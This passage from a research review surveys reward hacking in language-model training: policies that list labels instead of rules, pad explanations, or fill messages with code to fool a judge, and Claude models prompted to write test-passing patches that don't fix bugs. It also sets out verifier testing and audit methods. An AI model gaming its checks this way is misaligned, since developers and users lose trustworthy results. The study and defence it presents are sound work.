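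The company also tried forbidding the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The policy then exploited the word more, apparently because the new rule made the visible score hard to raise. Penalising a known trigger can therefore increase its use if the penalty makes the honest task too difficult. Each row seems to describe one run, so the differences between 47, 51 and 58 steps mean little, but the contrast between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

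### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

The same trade-off seems to occur without an artificial keyword. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the output gave every listed train its correct label, so a model could also pass by listing the labels, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

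To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, then applied the same output again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming, because a list uses the old names.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model were trained for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that used renamed trains. With the original verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the verifier that used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, so this is good evidence that the verifier's error caused the behaviour, though there was only one run of each kind.

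Some released models also listed labels, mainly on difficult tasks. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano did so 184 times, GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort 59 times, and the full GPT-5 once. Of all 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. This fits the third condition, since a list always passes and models are less likely to find the rule as tasks get harder. However, GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the lists, so the pattern depends heavily on one model.

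Difficulty alone doesn't make a model list labels. GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hardest tasks and never did so. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but two OLMo-3 models trained this way didn't show it either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3, produced 13 lists in 1,000 tasks. RLVR can evidently teach this shortcut, but doesn't always.

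### Leaky tests that did little damage

The strongest counterevidence comes from code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the errors of an existing test suite instead of adding artificial ones, and fixed the main analysis before the data were collected. Five pairs of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks for 400 steps. In each pair, one policy was rewarded on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a separate set of about 105 per task.

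The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the larger set. But on 292 held-out tasks, the policies trained with the larger set were only 0.20 points more accurate (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had set the acceptable loss in advance at less than 1.5 points, and two other model families also stayed within this limit.

The policies kept earning reward for wrong programs without learning to write more of them. Programs that failed the larger set made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share also didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps.

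The likely reason is that these errors have no common trigger. A wrong program passes because the tests for one particular task miss its bug, and the same bug in another task usually gets no reward. A trigger such as writing "Certainly" or listing labels can be used on every prompt. The wrong programs also looked like honest attempts, and the untrained models already wrote most of the typical ones. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they received the same advantage, so the update didn't favour the wrong one.

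These results deserve a lot of weight because the study used natural errors and a direct comparison. But both sets of policies improved by only about two points on the held-out tasks, so a bad reward had little progress to undo. The study could rule out only losses above 0.75 points, roughly a third of that improvement, so some harm is still possible.

The raw count of false positives also overstates how much wrong code earned reward. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger test set, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems with the larger set, such as invalid inputs or tests that rejected correct code. The models were small and the tasks short, so larger policies might still find shortcuts that work across tasks.

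### Predicting harm before training

Zhang's audit predicted fairly well where wrong rewards would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per task, and the audit measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed a larger set, as a share. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The average damage from these errors was close to zero.

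#### Selection error and the direction of the mistake

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the kind of damage. Their models explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role. For each decision, a program calculated exactly which features mattered. An explanation's true score combines precision and recall, so citing irrelevant features lowers it.

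The researchers then built faulty verifiers and tested them on pairs of prepared explanations. A verifier's selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. They also checked whether each verifier's scores were too high on average, which they call optimistic, or too low. The table shows the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model whose true score started at 0.731. Where they ran two seeds, the score is the average.

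| What the verifier checks | Selection error | True score after training | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.871 | cited fewer features |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.653 | cited more features |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | cited more features |
| Only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 | stopped learning |
| The exact score, but misreading 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.663 | learned from noisy rewards |

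The second and third verifiers are optimistic and ignore irrelevant features, so the policy padded its explanations, much like an answer that lists every food. The fourth verifier had the highest selection error, but its errors did less damage than the padding errors. It gave nearly every output the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore estimate the damage by multiplying a constant by the selection error and the share of steps that produce an update. In their first set of runs, the constant was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. But a pessimistic verifier can do almost as much harm as an optimistic one. The verifier that misread features was pessimistic, and its policies ended almost as low as those that learned to pad.

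A second implementation produced a similar type of damage, but the size differed. The verifier in the second row did 0.218 points of damage in the first set of runs. In the replication, it did damage in all ten runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096 points. The formula was fitted after the first set of runs, and it needs a short pilot run to estimate how many steps will produce an update. The formula is better evidence for what a policy will learn to do than for how much accuracy the policy will lose.

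#### Simulating when hacking starts

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of a known form of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs exploit the verifier. Its 325 runs used programming tasks with two known loopholes. How often a model exploits a loophole before training isn't enough to predict the onset. Models that did so more often sometimes took longer to reach it, and the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of outputs per prompt also affected the timing.

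For each prompt, Deng and colleagues' simulator stores the probabilities that the output will be correct, exploit the loophole, or do neither. It draws simulated outputs from these probabilities, updates the probabilities using patterns learned from real training runs, and repeats. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the outcomes of eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model.

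The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using the median of five real runs to predict the median of five others with the same set-up gave a larger error, 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. The researchers also used the simulator to find an order of prompts that delayed the onset by 96.6%.

This method is useful when a developer knows about a loophole and can't fix it. It requires real training runs and a detector that recognises the hacking, so it can't reveal an unknown trigger. The published results cover only two loopholes in code.

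### What a false-positive rate predicts

A false-positive rate measured on the untrained policy's outputs estimates how many wrong outputs will earn reward at the start of training. If the errors are random, the rate also helps predict how much they will slow learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Large differences in accuracy can therefore indicate whether training will help.

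When a verifier's errors are systematic, its false-positive rate is a poor guide to how accurate the trained policy will be. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right number with verifiers that accepted only those on one side. The one-sided verifiers accepted fewer wrong answers, but their policies ended up less accurate, especially with OLMo. A one-sided error probably teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

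When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on decimal sums, accepting answers within 0.01% of the right number stopped progress, and larger tolerances made accuracy fall. The sums had long answers that the model could already get close to, so an answer with wrong final digits often earned full reward. The checker from Xin's audit that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 has the same 0.01% tolerance.

Short training runs can also miss an exploitable error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Policies never exploited two of them and took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit the other six, so a 50-step trial would have shown no exploitation.

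Testing the verifier alone can show how reliably it accepts a particular trigger, but not how often the policy will produce that trigger or how often its attempts to solve the task will succeed. Both rates change during training.

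## Testing a verifier before training compared with red-teaming a policy

Red-teaming a policy means trying to make a language model produce harmful or unwanted outputs, usually by writing prompts that lead it to do so. Testing a verifier also means trying to cause failures, but the tester submits finished outputs to the verifier, so testing can start before anyone has trained a policy.

| | Testing a verifier | Red-teaming a policy |
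|---|---|---|
| What is under test | The checker or judge that assigns the reward | The trained language model |
| What the tester supplies | Outputs, each with a question and usually a reference answer | Prompts |
| What counts as success | The verifier accepts a wrong output | The policy produces a harmful or unwanted output |
| Who knows the truth | The tester, who made the output wrong on purpose | Whoever reads the output afterwards |
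| Cost per trial | One verdict | At least one generated output and a review of it |
| What developers fix | The extraction rule, the comparison, the judge or the rubric | The model's training, its instructions or the filters around it |

Passing a verifier test is no evidence that a policy would pass red-teaming, or vice versa. Suppose a math judge accepts "{" as a correct answer. A tester can find this error by submitting "{" to the judge with a question and its reference answer. A red-teamer who got the policy to write "{" would not count it as a failure, because the output is harmless. If the red-teamer got the policy to give dangerous instructions, that would reveal a serious problem with the policy but would not show whether the judge accepts wrong answers.

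A red-teamer can't label an output in advance, since the policy hasn't written it yet. A person or another language model has to decide afterwards whether it is harmful, and teams often use a model when there are many outputs. This model can make the same kinds of error as any other judge. If it misses harmful outputs, the policy will look safer than it is, so a team should test the judge before red-teaming with it.

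A rule-based checker is also easier to repair than a policy. A developer can read its code, change one line and rerun every probe in minutes. Sometimes reading the code is enough to find the error. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a bug report on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in web software. The reporter worked out from the source code that one verifier, which checks whether an agent has deleted a record, would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated records. To repair a policy, developers usually have to train it further, which can alter its behaviour elsewhere. The same is true of a judge if rewriting its prompt doesn't help.

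### Strings that no policy writes yet

If a verifier rewards a brace or 1,000 random characters, that is a valid finding even if the test case looks silly, because the verifier should reject wrong outputs whoever wrote them. The policy may also start writing such strings later. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the revised version of their paper on mathematical verifiers, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that they built their set of 13 patterns around two that a policy had discovered during training.

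A developer may also reuse a verifier to train later policies. The judge that Huang and colleagues used before fine-tuning accepted many of their probes, but the policy trained with it exploited none of them. They suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to do so and warn that a stronger one might be. They didn't test this, but a developer who plans to reuse a judge still has reason to fix it.

An unnatural string can also reveal a more general weakness. A judge that accepts a brace because it fills in the missing answer itself may also accept an unfinished solution, which is a much more natural output for a policy.

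How urgent the repair is still depends on how likely the policy is to produce the wrong output. A policy can produce an empty output by ending the text at once, but if it gives each token of a particular 100-token string a 1% chance, the whole string has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and will never appear by accident. A developer can calculate this probability for any string by running the policy on it once. This is only a lower limit on the risk, because close variants of the string may also work.

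A string that the policy is unlikely to produce can still be exploited when someone else writes the output. For example, a student who knows the 100-token string could paste it into an essay that a judge grades. Nonsense strings matter in red-teaming for the same reason, since a user can paste one into a prompt even if no ordinary user would think of it.

### A testing procedure

One example question is "A train leaves at 2 pm and arrives at 5 pm. How long is the journey?", with the reference answer "3 hours". A developer could test a verifier for such questions as follows.

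1. Write an acceptance contract, a short document that defines which outputs earn the reward. It should state whether the answer needs a marker, whether "180 minutes" is acceptable, how much rounding to allow and what to do with two conflicting answers. Without these decisions, testers can't label their probes consistently.
2. Collect correct outputs in varied forms. Some should come from the policy and some from a stronger model, because the policy's answers may become more complicated as it improves. Have people confirm that the outputs satisfy the contract.
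3. Make wrong outputs by changing one thing at a time in the correct ones, such as a number, a unit or a negation. If the verifier rejects "4 hours" but accepts "3 minutes", it is probably ignoring the unit. Edits that preserve the meaning belong in the set as well, as in the tests of stability and sensitivity.
4. Run null outputs, including an empty string, punctuation, a pasted question, an opening phrase and a solution that stops before the answer. Also submit one fixed answer, such as "0", to every question. Accepting it where 0 is correct isn't an error, but the total shows how much reward a policy could earn without reading the questions.
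5. Run a stricter verifier on the same outputs and on a few thousand outputs from the untrained policy. As in Ray's paired tests, the cases that only the looser verifier accepts are candidate false positives.
6. Have people inspect the disagreements without knowing which verifier accepted which output. Some will turn out to be correct outputs that the stricter verifier rejects. The reviewers should also read a random sample of outputs that both verifiers accept, since the comparison can't reveal errors they share.
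7. Harden the verifier one change at a time and rerun the whole set after each change, so that it is clear which errors each change removes and which correct outputs it costs.
8. Retest on unseen edits and on correct outputs. The unseen edits should be of a different kind. If the developer fixed the handling of minutes, testing with seconds shows little, while testing with negations or hedges shows whether the repair left other errors in place.
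9. Keep every failure as a regression test, with its exact text, question, reference answer and expected verdict. Run these tests again whenever the judge, its prompt or the parsing library changes.

A small first set for the train question might look like this, if the contract requires a marked final answer and allows other units.

| Output | Should earn the reward? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
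| Final answer: 180 minutes | yes | Conversion of units |
| Final answer: three hours | yes | Number words |
| Final answer: 3 minutes | no | Wrong unit |
| Final answer: 4 hours | no | Nearby value |
| Final answer: not 3 hours | no | Negation |
| Final answer: 3 hours or 4 hours | no | Hedging |
| Final answer: | no | Missing answer after the marker |

Testers can also use each wrong output that a verifier accepts to find more. Ray kept the outputs that only the loose verifier accepted, altered them further and tested them again. For arithmetic, the share of test cases that only the loose verifier accepted rose from 51.3% to 100% in one round. This method explores a known weakness efficiently, but it is less likely to uncover unrelated weaknesses because each new test case is a variation of an old one.

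The strict verifier is only a proxy for the truth. Ray notes that its false-positive rate of zero applies to the generated cases and doesn't prove that it would reject every wrong output. The procedure therefore needs people as well as a second program.

### What a probe with no acceptances proves

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted none of the 471 random strings. If its true acceptance rate for such strings is r, the chance of no acceptances in 471 independent probes is (1 − r)⁴⁷¹, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/471, or 0.64%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.64%.

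The same shortcut, 3 divided by the number of probes, works for any reasonably large test in which the verifier accepts none of the probes. The last column of the table shows how many acceptances the bound would allow in a training step if all 8,192 outputs were of the kind tested.

| Probes, none accepted | 95% upper bound on the rate | Acceptances among 8,192 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 246 |
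| 471 | 0.64% | 52 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 8 |
| 24,600 | 0.012% | 1 |

So a clean result on 471 probes still allows about 52 rewarded errors in one step. In practice there would be fewer, because a policy seldom writes only random strings. If 1% of its outputs were random strings, the bound would allow about one rewarded error every two steps.

Even if the verifier accepted 52 random strings, the policy wouldn't necessarily learn to write them. At that rate, random strings would earn less reward than ordinary attempts unless the policy solved fewer than 0.64% of the questions. The danger is greatest on prompts the policy never solves.

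The bound also holds only for outputs like those in the test. A judge that accepts no random strings may still accept braces or empty outputs. The bound can mislead even within a single pattern. If a pattern has five versions and each question gets one at random, each version appears about 94 times, so the bound for any one version is about 3.2%. Testing on 471 mathematical problems also can't show how a judge would treat random strings in answers about medicine.

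When testers search through many strings and report the most successful one, its measured success rate is likely to be too high because it is partly due to luck, so they should test that string again on new questions. Testers can also underestimate how often a hardened verifier rejects correct outputs. If it rejects none of 100 correct outputs, its true false-negative rate on such outputs could still be as high as 3%.

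### Rajan's audit of code tests

Wrongly labeled probes can distort an audit more than a small sample can. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs in which a test suite decides whether a fix works. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 127 patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Writing them cost $1.43 in total, excluding the cost of running them.

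The first version of the audit reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) accepted such a patch. For three of these tasks, however, every passing patch was the correct fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs, and found that 11 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently. This figure could still be too high, because a patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the figure to 8.2%.

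The result also depended on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an accepted patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 57.8% of the tasks on average, or 32.0% when its prompt didn't include part of the reference fix. A policy in training doesn't normally see the reference fix, so the 32.0% figure is more relevant to what it might find.

Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the bad patches, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. If used as rewards, those tests would have penalised correct programs. In the run without a check against the reference fix, a judge concluded that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later run had also overwritten the file of accepted patches, so 19 of the 20 patches that the new tests targeted differed from the ones Rajan had verified.

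Controlled edits and attacks can find different errors. Rajan altered the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, for example by scaling numbers or replacing them with missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it gave full reward even when a table's locations were missing. An AI agent had an hour per task to cheat the graders and failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with a faulty grader. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is accurate.

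### An exploit in Gaia2

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that few testers would have thought to try. Gaia2 is a benchmark for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, contacts and a calendar. The benchmark's verifier can also supply the training reward.

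The verifier ignores actions that only read information, and compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions written by people. It makes several checks:

- The agent has to use the same tools the same number of times.
- Actions that depend on each other have to occur in the right order.
- In timed tasks, an action can be at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.
- Fields such as an email's ID have to match exactly.
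- A judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, decides whether free text such as the body of a message is equivalent to the correct version.

In the search scenarios, the agent has to find information and report it, so the only action that counts is the final message to the user. The exact rules can check little beyond whether the agent sent one message, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge.

When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with this verifier, it learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code. In their published example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent announced the answer but then wrote a long series of nested conditions for counting attendees instead of a name, and the judge accepted the message.

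The paper describes the judge as overwhelmed by the code but doesn't test why. The judge may also have filled in the missing result, like the judges that accepted unfinished solutions, because the code seemed to describe a calculation and the judge's prompt contained the correct answer.

Froger and colleagues added a second question that asks the judge to check the message's style independently of the task. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and they saw no further reward hacking. The account is useful because the agent found the error by itself, but they don't report how often the exploit succeeded before or after the repair. They also don't report how often the style check rejects correct messages, which could matter if a user asks for code.

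#### How Froger and colleagues test their verifier

Froger and colleagues test a verifier by starting with the correct actions and making changes that should either preserve or reverse its verdict. A tester might reword an email, which should still pass, or send it to the wrong person, which should fail. These tests are quick to rerun after a change to the verifier. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the tests catch only anticipated errors and that the altered actions may not resemble what an agent would do.

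They therefore also hand-labelled 450 records of real agents and compared their verifier with a simpler one that gave the same judge all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Exact rules and narrow questions for the judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These figures imply that about 300 of the 450 records were failures. The judge alone wrongly accepted about 100 of them, and the combined verifier only one or two. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the combined verifier's results only slightly, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.89 with either model. This is good evidence for checking as much as possible with exact rules and asking a judge only narrow questions.

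The verifier's precision of 0.99 is weaker evidence that it would withstand training, because it could still make a serious error on kinds of output that the test didn't include. The 450 records came from various models attempting the benchmark, apparently not from the agent that had learned the exploit. Changing a name or a recipient in a correct action wouldn't produce a page of nested conditions like the agent's either. The agent's message would make a good regression test, along with variants that contain other kinds of code.

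### What only a training run reveals

Training exposed the Gaia2 exploit because it produces outputs that no tester has written. A training run also shows which known errors the policy reaches, how fast they spread and whether they replace real attempts at the task. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* identifies groups of tasks whose verifiers ignore unwanted changes, but doesn't measure how those errors would affect training. Zhang ran the comparison that the first version of Rajan's audit called for, and found that leaky code tests did little damage to small models.

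The verifier's error rates can also change as the outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that worked without reference answers. As the models writing the outputs became stronger, the share of wrong outputs it accepted rose from 32% to 83%. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on a fixed set of outputs understate how often a policy will produce exploitable errors, though they found no study that measured this directly in training.

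A clean training run shows only that one policy, with one random seed and a certain number of steps, didn't exploit the verifier. The judge that Huang and colleagues used before fine-tuning illustrates that a verifier can still be unsound after such a run. Because verifier tests and training runs can each miss errors, developers also need to check rewarded outputs during training.

### Audits during training

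The simplest audit grades a sample of outputs with a better verifier at each saved checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. It takes few resources, but it can detect a verifier error only after the policy has begun to exploit it.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a broader routine for a training run with 147 environments. Every one to three days, its developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions. They looked for impossible events, such as two final results in one session, unusual numbers of crashes, and known signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with identical scores, which often meant that one constant answer was earning a reward. For each environment, they reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions to check what it did. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before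 acting on it.

Reading the highest-scoring outputs makes sense because a successful exploit earns a high reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, however, thousands of outputs share the top score, so it is better to read a random sample of the accepted outputs. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 1,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the outputs accepted at that point in training were wrong.

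#### Choosing which outputs to audit

Audits can also correct the reward while the policy is learning. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Li and colleagues who studied empty outputs) ran a verifier that needs few resources on every output, and a more reliable one on a limited share of the outputs the first accepted. They call an output a hack if the first verifier accepts it and the more reliable one rejects it.

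The method first audits the groups with the fewest accepted outputs. GRPO reinforces an accepted output most strongly when few others in its group are accepted, so catching a hack that is the only accepted output in its group reduces the reinforcement of hacking far more than catching one of seven accepted hacks. If the method checks every accepted output in a group, the group with one also needs only one audit instead of seven.

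Giving a caught hack the normal reward for failure isn't always enough. If the hack was the only accepted output, its group then produces no update, and hacks elsewhere in the batch still get reinforced. Li, Wang and colleagues instead gave a caught hack a reward of

2b − a,

where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for an ordinary failure. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is −1. A lone hack in a group of eight then gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven failures get +0.38, so the update pushes the policy away from the hack as strongly as it would have pushed towards it.

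The method was tested on programming problems where a policy could define its own test function, which the low-compute verifier then ran. Training started from a version of Qwen3-4B that already produced hacks in 24.2% of its outputs, and continued for 40 steps. Each method could audit about a third of the accepted outputs and used the same penalty. The ranges cover three random seeds.

| Which accepted outputs the reliable verifier checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
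|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Outputs chosen at random | 45.6–55.8% |
| Groups chosen at random | 36.3–51.7% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted outputs | near 0% |

Checking the groups with the fewest accepted outputs removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps and needed about half as many audits as either random method. It needed fewer because the number of audits allowed was a share of the accepted outputs, which fell as hacks disappeared. A separate comparison checked the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs. Late in training, 46.37% of outputs were hacks when caught hacks got the ordinary failure reward, compared with 0.04% with the stronger penalty.

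The method works only if its budget covers enough of the accepted outputs. When it could check only a tenth of them, hacks still made up 40.2% and 45.0% of the outputs in two runs. Checking a fifth brought hacks below 0.3%. A developer can estimate before training whether a budget will work by applying the audit to outputs from the starting policy and adding up the advantages that hacks would still receive. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this total correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking.

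Li, Wang and colleagues got similar results in a second environment, an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy could change the target number to match its own answer. Hacks fell to 0.08% of outputs when they audited the groups with the fewest accepted outputs first, compared with 50.12% in one run when they chose groups at random. Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted outputs first took 28% as many audits as checking every accepted output, and accuracy on new problems stayed within about two percentage points of what full auditing achieved.

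These results are strong for small models in two coding environments, but every run started after hacking had become common and lasted only 40 steps. They don't show how well the method would catch a rare trigger before it spreads, or whether hacking would return later. In both environments, it was also practical to run the reliable verifier on every output.

For mathematical answers or essays, the more reliable verifier used for the audit would often be a stronger judge, which also makes errors. If it accepted an empty output, the audit would leave that reward in place while penalising the alternatives, pushing the policy towards empty outputs. The auditing judge therefore needs the same tests as the verifier it checks.
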